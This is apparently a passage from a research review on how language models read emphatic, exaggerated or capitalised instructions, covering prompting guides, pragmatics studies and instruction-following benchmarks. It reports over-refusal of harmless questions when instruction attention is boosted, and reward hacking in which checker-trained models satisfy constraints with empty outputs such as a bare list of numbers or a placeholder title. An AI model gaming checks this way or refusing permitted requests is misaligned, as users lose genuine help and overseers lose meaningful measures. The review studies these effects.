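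Too much attention to an instruction can make a model over-interpret it. In one test, models were instructed to refuse requests about a list of harmful topics. Some of the test questions were harmless but sounded dangerous, such as how to "blow up" on social media. As the researchers raised SpotLight's target, the models refused more of both the harmful requests and the harmless ones. An older method, PASTA, adds a fixed boost regardless of how much attention the instruction already has. It made two of the seven models refuse every harmless question. At an extreme setting, SpotLight made Qwen2.5-7B produce incoherent text.

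The researchers changed numbers inside the models without changing the prompt, so the models had no new evidence that the user was unusually worried about safety. The experiment therefore confirms that extra weight on an instruction can, by itself, make a model apply it too broadly.

SpotLight would only partly solve the user's problem with "ONE sentence", because it increases the influence of the marked words but cannot record whether the limit is a hard or soft constraint. In most tests, the researchers marked all of the instructions together, which shows that instructions can benefit from more attention relative to the surrounding text, but not that a user could raise one demand above another. They leave the effect of marking an unimportant passage to future work. The method also requires access to the model's internals, which users of commercial assistants do not have.

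### Repeating an instruction

Venkateswaran and Contractor also tested repetition, using 300 conversations with five user messages each. Accuracy fell by about 20% over the conversation when the instructions appeared only at the start, but by only about 5% when every message repeated them. SpotLight did better than repetition even when the instructions appeared once, and combining the two helped further.

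Repetition clearly works as a reminder in this setting. By the fifth message, several long replies have followed an instruction given in the first, whereas a repeated instruction is close to the point where the model begins to write. A user who writes "One sentence. One sentence only" in a single short message doesn't get this benefit, so any effect of the repetition there has to come from the emphasis.

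The models in this experiment date from 2023 and 2024, and newer ones may need fewer reminders. Anthropic has reported that it used to repeat instructions for earlier models that needed the repetition. Its developer guide *Prompting Claude Fable 5* describes that model as retaining instructions well across long, complex tasks.

Neither set of experiments included threats, offers of a tip, rudeness or claims that a task was urgent, and the results for capitals are a poor guide to how a model would respond to them. "My boss will fire me" adds new information, so a model could respond to the situation it describes as well as to the force of the demand.

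### When strong wording makes a model do too much

Evidence about how emphasis affects current models comes more from developers' observations than from published experiments. The best-documented complaint is that phrases like "CRITICAL: You MUST use this tool when..." make models overuse tools, such as web search or a command that opens a file. For example, a travel assistant might search the web to answer a question about a timetable that the user has just pasted in. Anthropic reports this overuse for Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, which respond more strongly to the system prompt than earlier models did, and recommends writing "Use this tool when..." instead.

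That change removes the emphasis, but the model should still use the tool in the situations the developer describes. A model that follows instructions well does not need the capitals to do so.

Phrases without capitals or absolute words can also cause overuse. Anthropic gives the example "If in doubt, use [tool]", which widens the range of situations in which the model should act. "You MUST use this tool" might work in the same way, by making the model apply the condition more loosely. Anthropic gives no figures that would separate the effect of capitals from that of a broad condition.

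Anthropic also still uses emphatic words in its own sample prompts. One for coding includes "MUST read the file before answering", and another, on formatting, includes "NEVER output a series of overly short bullet points". The first is close to a real requirement, since Claude can only guess at what is in a file it hasn't opened. The second is a matter of taste, and Anthropic warns that a block of instructions like that one can go too far on Claude Fable 5.1. That model already uses less formatting, so the instructions can suppress structure that the content needs.

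A plainly worded request can overshoot for the same reason. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6.2* advises developers to reconsider instructions like "be concise" because GPT-6.2 Astra is already more concise than earlier models. Users who learned to write "ONE sentence" to get three from a wordy assistant need to make the same adjustment.

### What developers now recommend

OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 prompting guide* has the fullest advice on absolute words. OpenAI tells developers to reserve "ALWAYS", "NEVER", "must" and "only" for what it calls true invariants, such as safety rules, required output fields and actions that should never happen. Engineers use MUST in a similar way in internet standards. For matters of judgment, such as when to search or ask a question, OpenAI recommends a decision rule that describes when the model should act.

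The council could apply this to its own assistant. "NEVER exceed 50 words" suits a notice board that has room for only 50 words. If the council just wants residents to keep reading, a decision rule would be better, such as "Keep it to about 50 words, but go over if a resident would otherwise miss a deadline". This is longer and much less forceful, but it covers the case where the first instruction would give the wrong result.

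OpenAI says older models needed detailed instructions to stay on track, but with GPT-5.5 these can restrict how the model looks for a solution or make its answers "overly mechanical". This explanation applies to long, prescriptive prompts in general, and absolute words are one part of such prompts.

More recent advice addresses other subjects, such as conflicting instructions. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* reports that GPT-6 Astra follows instructions better than its predecessors but can also be more sensitive to instructions in files it reads while working. Unclear or conflicting guidance in one of these files may make it stop work early. OpenAI recommends stating the order of priority in an ordinary sentence, for example that the user's instructions take precedence over the file's. Capitals could not establish this order reliably, because the file's author can use them too.

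Neither the GPT-6 guide nor the GPT-6.2 guide repeats the warning about absolute words. The newer models may handle such words better, or OpenAI may have prioritized other topics. In one of the sample prompts for GPT-6.2, the final answer "must always be fully self-contained", which fits the earlier advice if OpenAI regards this as a requirement without exceptions.

Anthropic gives similar advice in its guide for Claude Fable 5. A brief instruction is enough to steer most of the model's behaviour, and a short request for brevity works as well as a list of every habit to avoid. Instructions that developers wrote for older models are often too prescriptive and can make the output worse. Anthropic again advises giving a reason with the request. None of the guide's sample prompts contains a capitalised MUST or NEVER.

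Changing the wording of an instruction does not reliably change some behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2 normally reasons before it replies, and in Anthropic's tests an instruction to answer directly did not stop this reasoning at medium effort or above. Anthropic tells developers to lower the effort setting instead. For assistants that handle money, the company supplies a block of instructions telling Claude never to send a payment itself, but it warns that the block "doesn't enforce anything". A developer who needs a guarantee should have a person approve each payment, or give the assistant no tool that can make one.

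### How far the advice applies to users

Anthropic and OpenAI's advice is valuable because they observe their models in far more situations than any outside researcher, but they seldom publish how often a problem occurred or how much a change of wording helped. Anthropic tells developers to treat a technique described for a specific model as measured on that model, and to test it before applying it to another. The warning about "CRITICAL: You MUST" refers to Opus 4.5 and 4.6, so it is weak evidence about Fable 5.2.

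The guides are also mainly about system prompts and other standing instructions. A developer can try a rule on hundreds of sample conversations, see that the assistant now searches the web too often, and soften the wording before release. A user who types "ONE sentence. I mean it" sends it once, without testing the wording, and gets one reply. Anthropic links the overuse of tools to how Opus 4.5 and 4.6 respond to the system prompt in particular, so the same words in a user's message might have a weaker or different effect.

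## Do language models interpret exaggeration and emphasis as people do?

*Non-literal Understanding of Number Words by Language Models* tested whether GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro interpret exaggeration as people do, using the price statements from Kao and colleagues' study. All three models tended to take the stated prices literally.

### Taking prices at face value

In a typical prompt, Daniel tells a friend that his new electric kettle cost 47 dollars, and the language model estimates the probability that the kettle really cost some amount, such as 50 dollars. The researchers asked each question ten times and averaged the answers. The averages correlated with people's judgments at 0.41 for GPT-4o-mini, 0.53 for Claude and 0.37 for Gemini, compared with 0.97 for Kao and colleagues' RSA model.

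Only Claude's estimates of the probability of exaggeration rose consistently with the stated price, and they were closest to people's when the item was a kettle. The other two models' estimates were too low throughout.

The models also reversed the pragmatic halo, strongly favouring exact readings of round prices, whereas people had slightly favoured exact readings of sharp ones. An assistant with this bias would treat "500 words" as a stricter limit than "487 words".

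The models also differed from people in Kao and colleagues' other experiment, about whether the buyer thought the item was expensive. People thought this was more likely when the buyer exaggerated. GPT-4o-mini mostly gave the same high estimate whether or not the buyer was exaggerating. Gemini distinguished the two cases, but its estimates were too high. Claude rated it less likely when the buyer exaggerated. A model that made Claude's mistake with "ONE sentence" would treat a user who was exaggerating as caring less about brevity than one who meant exactly one.

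### Knowledge that the models did not apply

A model could misinterpret a statement that a kettle cost 10,000 dollars because its estimates of kettle prices are wrong. To check for this, the researchers asked the models how likely someone was to pay each price, without mentioning anything a buyer had said. The models' estimates correlated with people's at between 0.89 and 0.93. Their estimates of how likely a buyer was to find each price expensive also correlated with people's, at 0.95 for GPT-4o-mini, 0.97 for Claude and 0.78 for Gemini.

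The researchers then put each model's estimates into the RSA equations. The resulting interpretations correlated with people's at over 0.9, while the same models had done far worse when asked for an interpretation directly. Since the models had supplied the background knowledge that the calculation needs, the researchers concluded that they reasoned poorly with this knowledge.

This conclusion needs qualifying because the equations also need a list of the speaker's possible goals, which the researchers supplied. The models may have failed partly because they did not account for the possibility that a buyer might not care about conveying the number. The researchers also fitted two parameters to people's answers, which helped the equations match those answers.

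Worked examples in the prompt improved the models' answers. In the full example, Anne says that her new toaster cost 1,000 dollars. The reasoning that follows starts from the fact that toasters rarely cost so much, turns to what Anne might want to convey, and ends with the conclusion that she is probably exaggerating because she is upset about the price. The researchers also tried shorter examples that covered only usual prices or only the speaker's goals.

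| Method | GPT-4o-mini | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Gemini 1.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct question | 0.41 | 0.53 | 0.37 |
| Full worked example | 0.58 | 0.56 | 0.60 |
| Example about usual prices only | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.77 |
| Example about the speaker's goals only | 0.47 | 0.55 | 0.50 |
| RSA equations with the model's estimates of prices, feelings and word choice | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.76 |

(The figures are correlations with people's answers.)

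A reminder of what toasters usually cost worked better than the full example, which fits the idea that the models had the knowledge but were not applying it. But the published examples also use different questions. The question in the full example is about Anne's opinion of the price, while those in the shorter ones are about the price itself, which the models then had to estimate. All of the examples also include an exaggerated price, so the models may simply have learned to expect exaggeration in this test.

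### Does the literal lean persist?

These three models date from 2024 and are several generations old. *CogGym* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) repeated the price experiment as part of a comparison of 50 models with people across 258 psychology experiments. Gemini 3.1 Pro's answers had a squared correlation of 0.39 with people's, or a correlation of about 0.62. That correlation is well above Gemini 1.5 Pro's 0.37 and about the same as the older model achieved with the full worked example. A new group of 30 people had a squared correlation of 0.79 with the original participants, so noise in the human data doesn't fully explain the newer model's remaining shortfall.

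In one of Wu and colleagues' examples, a buyer says a new laptop cost 51 dollars. People gave about 19% probability to that exact price and spread the rest over prices up to about 1,000 dollars. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave the literal price 100% in every run, and GPT-5.2 gave it about 80% on average. Claude Opus 4.7 gave it 90–95% in half of its runs and rated every price equally likely in the other half.

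This example resembles "ONE sentence", because the stated number is implausibly low. But Wu and colleagues chose it to illustrate severe disagreement, so it is not typical. The literal answer is also defensible, since someone who is asked whether a laptop was expensive might well be pleased to report a bargain. Gemini's certainty is harder to defend. An assistant that was equally certain about a one-sentence limit would have no reason to consider other interpretations.

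Language models interpret some kinds of inexact meaning well. *On the Same Wavelength?* (2025) tested them on a game in which a player gives a clue to a hidden number on a scale. For example, "early winter" was a clue to 70 on a scale from hot (0) to cold (100), and people guessed about 76 on average. The best models guessed nearly as accurately as people, and their guesses correlated with people's at over 0.9 without special prompting. But the clues in this game are honest attempts to convey the number, so a model can do well without considering that a speaker might say one number and mean another.

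Cao, Korhonen and Liu (2026), in *PILAPS*, tested eight models on multiple-choice questions about irony, indirect requests and other kinds of implied meaning, in English and Chinese. Gemini 3.5 Flash answered 97% of the purpose-written English questions correctly. On harder English questions based on a television comedy, it scored higher than the average of ten native speakers in all three categories. The other models did worse, and 79% of the eight models' errors on the purpose-written English questions were literal readings. On the comedy questions, literal readings made up a larger share of the models' errors than of people's. Weaker models therefore still tend to read too literally, but the strongest model made few errors of any kind. None of the questions tested hyperbole.

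*VakyArth* (2026) found that four models tended to interpret figurative remarks in Indian languages literally. When a remark's literal reading contradicted its actual meaning, the models identified the contradiction only 23% of the time and accepted the literal reading 54% of the time.

With idioms, by contrast, *Multilingual Idioms in Sentences and Conversations Across High-, Medium-, and Low-Resource Languages* (2026) found that GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro preferred the figurative meaning when the context did not show which meaning was intended. Gemini had the strongest preference and recognised literal uses only 51% of the time, compared with 64% for Mixtral, an older model with almost no preference. A model can learn an idiom's familiar figurative meaning from other texts, but it has to work out the likely price of a "51-dollar" laptop. If this explains the difference, assistants should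 interpret stock exaggerations such as "I've told you a million times" better than an unusual limit on a particular task.

A correct interpretation does not show how a model reached it. *Assertion and Belief* (2026) tested 12 models on sentences like "It's raining, but I don't believe it", which sound odd because the speaker denies believing what they just asserted. The models mostly recognised that these sentences were odd, but their judgments did not follow from their own estimates of what a speaker would say and what a listener would conclude. A model could similarly learn that "one sentence" often means "something short" without considering why a particular user wrote it.

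### Turning intensifiers into numbers

Bennett and Goodman found that people imagine higher prices when they read longer and rarer intensifiers. Tabach (2026), in *Does Slightly Mean Somewhat?*, tested how Claude Haiku 4.5 acts on such words. The model read instructions like "Architects should spend slightly more time on innovation" and set the share of working time. Across ten words of different strengths, it chose only five typical values. "Slightly", "marginally", "somewhat" and "mildly" all led to 50%, while "drastically" and "dramatically" led to 70%. "Moderately" led to 45%, less than "slightly" did.

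When the prompt also gave the current share, that number mattered much more than the intensifier. Starting from 75%, all ten words typically produced 80%. This may be reasonable, since there is little room for a drastic increase. The results were stranger at 89%. The model always made a change for weaker words such as "slight" but never did for several of the stronger ones, so a user who wanted a bigger increase might get none. In its replies, the model typically pointed out that the shares had to add up to 100%.

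Tabach had no human answers to compare with the model's, and people might also treat "slightly" and "marginally" as the same. The experiment covers only one small model and one kind of task, but unlike the price experiments, it tests what a model does with an instruction.

### Detecting spoken emphasis

Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026), in *Language models represent more about emphasis than they can tell you*, tested how well language models could predict, from the text alone, the level of stress that audiobook readers put on words. Software had sorted the words into three levels using the pitch, loudness and timing of the recordings.

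When asked for the level of each word, Qwen3.8 27B was right for 58.6% of words without examples and 62.0% after seeing 500 examples. Giving each word its most common level, regardless of the sentence, would also have scored 62.0%. A linear probe, a simple classifier trained to predict the level from the numbers the model computes internally for each word, was right for 66.7%.

The probe beat the best prompted result by only 4.7 percentage points, but the gap was hard to close. Correcting for the model's tendency to favour certain levels raised its score to just 62.3%, and asking which words a reader would say longest and loudest did not help. The probe scored only 62.9% without information about the rest of the sentence, so it was not relying only on which words people usually stress.

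Prompted models seemed to rely on a rule of thumb about where stress falls. GPT-4o gave the highest level of stress to the last word in 81% of sentences, while the readers did so in 32%.

The study shows that a model's internal state can contain information that its answers do not reflect, but not that the model can use this information when it writes. In the price experiments, by contrast, the models could state kettle prices when asked but did not apply them to the buyer's remark. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis also suggest that the prompted model may be describing a plausible way to read the sentence, which need not match the recording. Two people reading the same text gave a word the same level only 64% of the time.

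Typed capitals show an assistant which word the user stressed, so it only has to infer what the user meant by the emphasis, not predict where it falls. Still, the study gives a reason for caution about asking a model to explain its own interpretation. An assistant that says it took "ONE sentence" as a strict limit may be giving an incomplete account of how the capitals affected its reply.

### Adding theories of meaning to the prompt

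Sato, Kawano and Yoshino (2025), in *Pragmatic Theories Enhance Understanding of Implied Meanings in LLMs*, gave models a short summary of either Grice's theory or relevance theory and told them to use it in their reasoning. They tested the models on 520 multiple-choice questions about irony, metaphor, indirect requests, polite deceptions and remarks that break Grice's maxims. The summary of Grice's theory raised every model's accuracy by 3.2 to 9.6 percentage points over the better of two ordinary prompts. The summary of relevance theory helped every model except Llama-3.1-8B. Naming a theory without describing it raised the larger models' scores by about 1 to 3 points.

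Sato and colleagues tested whether other impressive-sounding instructions would have the same effect. They told models to think in line with graph theory, computational complexity or a theory of grammar. They also invented two theories of interpretation, one of which claimed that meaning depends mainly on the physical distance between speaker and listener. Another prompt told the model to make a plan and then carry it out. None of these prompts did better than the full summaries of the real theories.

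However, naming the invented theory about distance, without describing it, often worked better than naming Grice's theory or relevance theory. The invented name included the word "pragmatics", which may have been enough to steer the models toward implied meaning. The full summaries helped more than the names alone, which suggests that their content matters too, though Sato and colleagues did not establish how it helps.

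The questions were also chosen to test non-literal meaning, so a prompt that made a model less likely to take any remark literally could have raised its score. To rule this out, the test would need many remarks that are meant literally, including strict limits.

The models that Sato and colleagues tested, such as GPT-4o and Qwen2.5, are also old. Among the newer models that Cao and colleagues tested, prompts to consider the speaker's thoughts and intentions reduced the share of errors that were literal readings, while general step-by-step reasoning slightly increased it. Some errors only shifted from the literal reading to another wrong one. Gemini 3.5 Flash, which already scored over 90% on average, did slightly worse with either kind of prompt.

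### From judging a speaker to following an instruction

In most of these experiments, the model interprets a remark made to someone else. It reads what Daniel told a friend, and the researcher then asks it what Daniel meant or what the kettle cost. But when a user writes "ONE sentence. I mean it", the assistant has to notice without being asked that the limit might be an exaggeration, decide what the user would accept, and write the summary.

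*Implicature in Interaction* (2025) comes closer to this situation by testing whether models can identify the implied intent of users' prompts. Larger models agreed with people more often than smaller ones did, particularly when the user was implicitly seeking guidance or expressing a feeling. But the models were still labelling the prompts, and a model could correctly label a user as frustrated and then write the same reply it would have written anyway.

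*Position* (2024) makes a similar distinction in a critique of tests of theory of mind, the ability to reason about what others think and want. Most such tests measure whether a model can predict another player's behaviour, not whether it adapts its own to that player. In simple games, models could be good at one and poor at the other.

An assistant may therefore judge exaggeration well and still follow exaggerated instructions literally, perhaps because its training rewarded exact compliance. A model may also give the wrong probability for a laptop's price and yet have learned from many conversations how long a summary people like. Researchers could test for these possibilities by giving an assistant the council document with "ONE sentence. I mean it", mentioning the agenda box in only half of the requests, and comparing the length of the summaries with what the users would have accepted.

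## Do instruction-following tests show whether a model knows which demands matter most?

Developers usually measure how well a model follows instructions by counting the demands it meets. This gives every demand the same weight, so a model can score well without identifying which ones the user would give up.

### How the usual tests count

Later instruction-following tests followed the design of IFEval, which Jeffrey Zhou and colleagues released in 2023. Its 541 prompts contain constraints that a program can check, such as a minimum length or a required keyword. According to *Verifier-Induced Support Reshaping in On-Policy Optimization* (2026), 305 of the prompts have one constraint, 179 have two and 57 have three.

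Suppose a test prompt asks for a summary of the bus document that is one sentence long, has no commas and includes the word "electric". For each constraint, a checker v returns 1 if the reply meets it and 0 if not. Tests of this kind report one or both of these scores:

share of constraints met = (v1 + v2 + v3) / 3

whole prompt passed = v1 × v2 × v3

A reply with a second sentence and a reply with a stray comma both get 2/3 on the first score and 0 on the second. A user with a one-line agenda box would reject the extra sentence and probably not notice the comma.

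Newer tests are harder but are scored in the same way. The best models now score close to 100% on IFEval, so *ComplexIF* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) spreads up to three checkable constraints over conversations with four to ten user messages. A model passes only if its final reply meets all of them. The best of 14 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, passed 48.4% of these tasks, and the average was 25.1%. GPT-5.4 or Claude Opus 4.6 had solved every task at least once in eight attempts, so none is impossible. The difficulty came mainly from combining constraints. Most models passed about a third as often with three constraints as with one.

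Xu and colleagues had a language model reword each constraint to sound natural in conversation, and discarded any version that changed a number or a quoted phrase. If the new wording made a limit sound casual, the program still enforced it exactly. Each constraint stayed in force until the end of the conversation. An assistant that applied a limit in the opening message only to the first answer would fail, even though some users would have meant it that way. *LIFT* (2026) addresses scope by including constraints that, unlike IFEval's, do not apply globally.

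A few researchers give partial credit. The annotators for *MCJudgeBench* (2026) could mark a constraint as partly met, and *Bridging Auxiliary Constraints to Resolve Instruction Following in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) scores qualities such as the level of detail on a scale from 0 to 1. These scores measure how far a reply missed a demand, but the user may care much more about a small miss than a large one.

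Tests with conflicting demands are more revealing, because the model has to choose between them. *ConInstruct* (2025) found that models were more likely to follow whichever constraint came later in the prompt. Following the later one makes sense if the user has changed their mind, but the order within one message may be accidental.

### Real constraints without their original wording

*SEQUOR* (Canaverde, Alves and colleagues, 2026) tests models on 1,446 constraints selected from real chatbot conversations in 2023, such as "Don't use any pronouns". It places them in 1,400 simulated conversations with 50 user messages each, and a language model judges whether each reply meets every constraint in force at that point.

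Accuracy fell as the conversations went on. With a single constraint, average accuracy across 11 models dropped by 26% between the first reply and the last. When the simulated user gradually added constraints, up to three, it dropped by 63%. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, the best of the 11, lost up to 12% with a single constraint and up to 40% with added constraints. Replacing an old constraint with a new one brought average accuracy back to its initial level, so the models could still follow a new constraint late in the conversation.

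The constraints are realistic, but the test does not preserve how users expressed them. Canaverde and colleagues removed near-duplicates and inserted the rest using fixed templates, so a constraint typed in capitals would look much like any other. They also removed constraints that their AI judges often disagreed on, such as "Write a creative response". The original conversations do not systematically record how much each user cared.

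### Two meanings of "hard constraint"

Some papers on instruction following use "hard constraint" for a demand about the form of the text. *On the Paradoxical Interference between Instruction-Following and Task Solving* (2026) counts length and keywords as hard constraints, and method, style and structure as soft ones. In this sense, a hard constraint is roughly one that a program can check. In planning, including the staff rota in *U-Define*, it is one that a plan must not break. (FollowBench, another test, adds to the confusion by reporting "hard" and "soft" satisfaction rates, as *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (2026) notes. These are ways of scoring replies, not kinds of demand.)

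A demand can be checkable without being important, and the reverse:

| | The user would not accept a breach | The user would trade it for something better |
|---|---|---|
| A program can check it | One sentence, for a one-line agenda box | 500 words, for a newsletter with room to spare |
| A program cannot easily check it | The summary must not misstate the recommendation | A friendly tone |

A test made up of checkable constraints leaves out the bottom row and treats both entries in the top row alike.

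### Does training on checkable demands make models too literal?

Developers also use these checkers to train models. The model writes several replies to a prompt, a program scores each one, and training makes replies like the high-scoring ones more likely. If the limit is 500 words, a 501-word reply gets no credit for that constraint, however good it is. A model trained this way might learn to treat every number as a strict limit, even when the user meant it loosely. This is a hypothesis, and the evidence for it is indirect.

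Yoon, Seo and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following*, trained small models with checkers in five set-ups. On IFBench, a successor to IFEval, the average constraint score rose from 27.0 to 44.9 out of 100, but answer quality, as rated by GPT-5.6 Sol, fell from 4.5 to 3.0 out of 10. Quality fell even on prompts where the model had met the constraints before training.

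Much larger models show a similar pattern. Among the leading models that Yoon and colleagues compared, those with higher constraint scores tended to answer the request less well. When the researchers asked DeepSeek V4 Pro for an explanation containing exactly five numbers, it returned only "No. 0 1 2 3 4,". The checker gave this full marks, but AI judges gave it 2 out of 10 for quality, compared with 9.33 for the model's answer to the same request without the constraint.

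Guo, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *IFDecorator*, describe a similar shortcut. A model asked for a blog title in double angle brackets could satisfy the checker by returning the placeholder "<<title>>". They wrote trap prompts to catch this behaviour and found it in 14.53% of cases after training with the checker alone. When training also required replies to pass a separate check on whether they did what the user intended, the rate was 7.60%.

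In these cases the models failed to do the task, which is different from misjudging how strict a limit is. The DeepSeek prompt asked for exactly five numbers. The results support only one part of the hypothesis, which is that training on checkers can make a model sacrifice usefulness to meet a checkable demand. A model with that tendency might well drop the warning about old cost figures to stay within a loose word limit, but neither study tested loose limits.

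Yoon and colleagues also show that the damage is avoidable. They start from Bayes' rule:

P(reply | request, constraint) ∝ P(constraint | reply, request) × P(reply | request)

A checker approximates the first factor on the right, whether the reply meets the constraint, but leaves out the second, how likely the reply would be as an answer to the request alone. That likelihood would be very low for "No. 0 1 2 3 4,". Their method, CALIF, estimates it with a copy of the model from before the training. Two of the older model's replies serve as reference points, one written with the constraint and one without. A reply that satisfies at least one constraint earns a small bonus if its likelihood falls between theirs. A reply above the upper point earns nothing, because a model can make its replies more likely by repeating itself. With CALIF, the average constraint score rose to 34.6, a smaller gain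 than before, while quality stayed at about 4.6.

Other evidence is harder to interpret. The three models from 2024 took round prices more exactly than sharp ones, as the hypothesis predicts, but that experiment did not examine their training. The frequent failures on ComplexIF don't count against the hypothesis, because a model can treat a word limit as strict and still miscount.

A direct test would compare a model before and after checker training, using requests with loose limits, such as "500 words" for a newsletter that has room for more. If the hypothesis is right, the trained model's replies would be closer to 500 words and would omit the warning more often.

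### Choosing which demand to drop

*AWARE-US* (Kurmaz, 2026) tests priorities directly by making it impossible to meet every demand. A customer asks an assistant for a car, such as an automatic Chevrolet pickup with rear-wheel drive, and the assistant asks about other requirements, such as price, fuel and size. No car in the catalogue meets every requirement, so the assistant has to drop the one the customer cares about least.

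Kurmaz built 122 cases. A program gave each additional requirement a weight that the assistant could not see. GPT-5 then wrote a short description of the customer that put the weights into words on a fixed scale, from "must-have" and "strongly prefer" down to "nice-to-have". A language model played the customer using only this description. In one sample dialogue, the customer is "pretty firm" on a price of at most 24,515 dollars and strongly prefers a large truck. Flex-fuel is a "nice-to-have", and 20 miles per gallon is a "nice floor". The assistant should clearly keep the price limit, but it has to compare two mild phrases to decide what to drop.

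The assistant could judge importance in three ways. With local weighting, it scored each requirement from 0 to 1 as soon as the customer answered the question about it. With global weighting, it read the whole dialogue and divided a total weight of 1 among the requirements. With pairwise ranking, it compared the requirements two at a time and counted how often each was judged more important. Kurmaz compared these with two methods that ignore what the customer cares about. One is a greedy method that drops whichever requirement leaves the fewest matching cars, as long as at least one remains, and the other is modelled on solver software.

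The table shows how often Qwen3-8B, without extra training, dropped the intended requirement:

| Method | Four requirements, only one of which can go | Four requirements, any of which can go | Two requirements, either of which can go |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local weighting | 46% | 55% | 63% |
| Global weighting | 66% | 40% | 66% |
| Pairwise ranking | 49% | 13% | 49% |
| Greedy | 44% | 13% | 49% |
| Solver-style | 15% | 10% | 22% |

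The first column is a poor test of whether the assistant understood the customer. When only one requirement could be dropped to produce a matching car, Kurmaz always made it the least important. An assistant could therefore find the right answer by trial and error, and the greedy method got 61% of these cases right with another model, Gemma-2-9B. The second column is more informative. Choosing at random among the four requirements would be right 25% of the time. Local weighting was right 55% of the time, so it did use the customer's words, but it still failed in nearly half the cases.

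Kurmaz also trained Qwen3-8B on four-fifths of the cases and tested it on the rest. After training, global weighting was best at choosing which requirement to drop, at 56%, compared with 52% for local weighting. Local weighting was better at the whole task, dropping the right requirement and recommending the intended car in 48% of cases, compared with 36% for global weighting. These figures are imprecise because the test set had only about 25 cases, so the difference between 52% and 56% is a single case.

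The models had only eight or nine billion parameters, so current assistants would probably do better. The customers are also unusually easy to interpret because GPT-5 described their flexibility honestly and on the same scale, so "must-have" always marked a top priority. A real customer might call all four requirements must-haves, and an assistant could do very well on AWARE-US and still be unable to handle that customer.

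### Serving the goal behind a request

*XYBench* (Yerukola, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models recognise when what a user asks for will not achieve what the user wants. In one example, a baker whose icing keeps sliding off asks how to thicken it, when the problem is that the cupcakes are still warm. Someone who asks how to shrink the font to fit three paragraphs in an agenda box has made the same kind of mistake, since they need a shorter text.

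The test has 8,115 questions. Most are synthetic, based on WikiHow guides, but 1,741 come from Stack Overflow and related sites, and the researchers collected 102 more, mainly about everyday problems such as cooking and sewing. Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged the answers of five models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and those that people had originally given:

| Share of answers that... | Stack Overflow, models | Stack Overflow, people | Hand-collected questions, models | Hand-collected questions, people |
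|---|---|---|---|---|
| address the stated request | 75–86% | 58% | 82–86% | 46% |
| offer a solution to the underlying problem | 59–71% | 67% | 48–63% | 95% |
| focus mainly on that solution | 35–41% | 55% | 29–36% | 82% |
| identify the misconception | 47–60% | 79% | 45–52% | 79% |

The models often chose better answers than they wrote. When given a literal answer and one that corrected the misconception, they chose the correction for 71–84% of the Stack Overflow questions. When the researchers stated the user's underlying goal in the prompt, the models focused on it more often, but most still did so less often than people.

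The comparison favours people somewhat, because the researchers worked out each Stack Overflow user's real goal from people's answers. They also removed questions from these sites where a literal answer would have been more helpful. A model that always looked for a hidden goal would therefore do well on XYBench but would annoy a user who really did need one sentence. Yerukola and colleagues blame literal answers partly on training that rewards compliance. This fits the hypothesis about checkers, but they tested finished models and did not isolate the effect of training.

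### Giving the model the priorities

For *SimGuide*, Shah (2026) wrote 47 planning tasks for nine invented users and labelled each constraint hard or soft in the planning sense, so the model does not have to infer how strict a constraint is.

Some prompts also described a past decision for each constraint. For example, a user who refuses flights after 8 p.m. had once turned down a 9:30 flight that was 120 dollars cheaper. Such a decision is better evidence of priority than capital letters, because it shows what the user gave up to keep the rule.

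The past decisions raised Llama 3.3 70B's score for respecting users' preferences from 0.71 to 0.80 out of 1. The gains for GPT-4o (0.83 to 0.86) and Claude Sonnet 4.5 (0.954 to 0.956) were too small for the test to distinguish from chance. Claude had little room to improve because it already had a perfect score on 35 of the 47 tasks. Shah also notes that the past decisions were generated from the same profiles as the constraints, so they contained no new information about the user, and real decisions might help more.

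Telling the models how to resolve conflicts made a clearer difference. Scores fell by 0.07 to 0.21 when the models weren't told to follow the stated order of priority among the user's work, family and other commitments. None of Shah's comparisons removed only the hard and soft labels, so the effect of the labels alone is unknown.

Travel agents use past decisions in a similar way. Sun, Cao and colleagues (2026) interviewed nine of them for *How Constraints and Preferences Shape Travel Planning*. One agent asks new clients about memorable trips. When clients described a special meal in Paris, the agent concluded that food mattered to them. The researchers also watched eight travellers try two AI planning tools in 2024. The tools mostly took requests at face value. One traveller who had mentioned a general interest in museums got an itinerary with four museum visits in three days.

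### A test with known tolerances

The most useful test would compare plain and emphatic versions of the same demand, where researchers know how much deviation each user would accept. They could give some participants a form with a one-line box and others a page with plenty of room, then ask everyone to request, in their own words, a summary to fit that space. Participants would also rate summaries of different lengths to show which they would accept.

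Take the earlier example of 100 users, of whom 20 need exactly one sentence and 80 only want something short. Suppose they all ask for "one sentence", and that 12 people in each group add "I mean it". Suppose also that the users with a strict limit rate a one-sentence summary 10 out of ten and a three-sentence one 0, while the flexible users rate them 6 and 10 because the longer one includes the warning about costs. These numbers are invented, but they show how an ordinary checker and the users could rank three assistants differently:

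| What the assistant writes | Replies that pass the checker | Average rating from users |
|---|---|---|
| Always one sentence | 100% | 6.8 |
| Always three sentences | 0% | 8.0 |
| One sentence after "I mean it", otherwise three | 24% | 8.7 |

The assistant that gets a perfect score from the checker pleases users least. But if the flexible users rated the one-sentence summary 9 instead of 6, always writing one sentence would be the best policy, with an average rating of 9.2. Researchers would therefore need to measure these ratings rather than assume that literal replies are worse.

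Even this test would not show whether the assistant treats emphasis as evidence or only reacts to it. To find out, the researchers could add a few earlier messages in which the user either rarely emphasises anything or writes MUST on almost every demand. They could then give the same final request in both cases and see whether the replies differ.

Existing work has some of the parts needed to test whether a model knows which demands matter most. AWARE-US has known priorities. Kurmaz's instructions to GPT-5 could easily be changed so that some customers exaggerate, but this would test how well models understand GPT-5's idea of exaggeration. The experiment with MAESTRO, a cinema chatbot that treats some restated preferences as hard constraints, gave real people preferences of known strength but did not compare plain and emphatic wording. IFEval++, which Xu and colleagues describe as IFEval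 with altered prompts, varies the wording but has no users whose tolerance could be measured.

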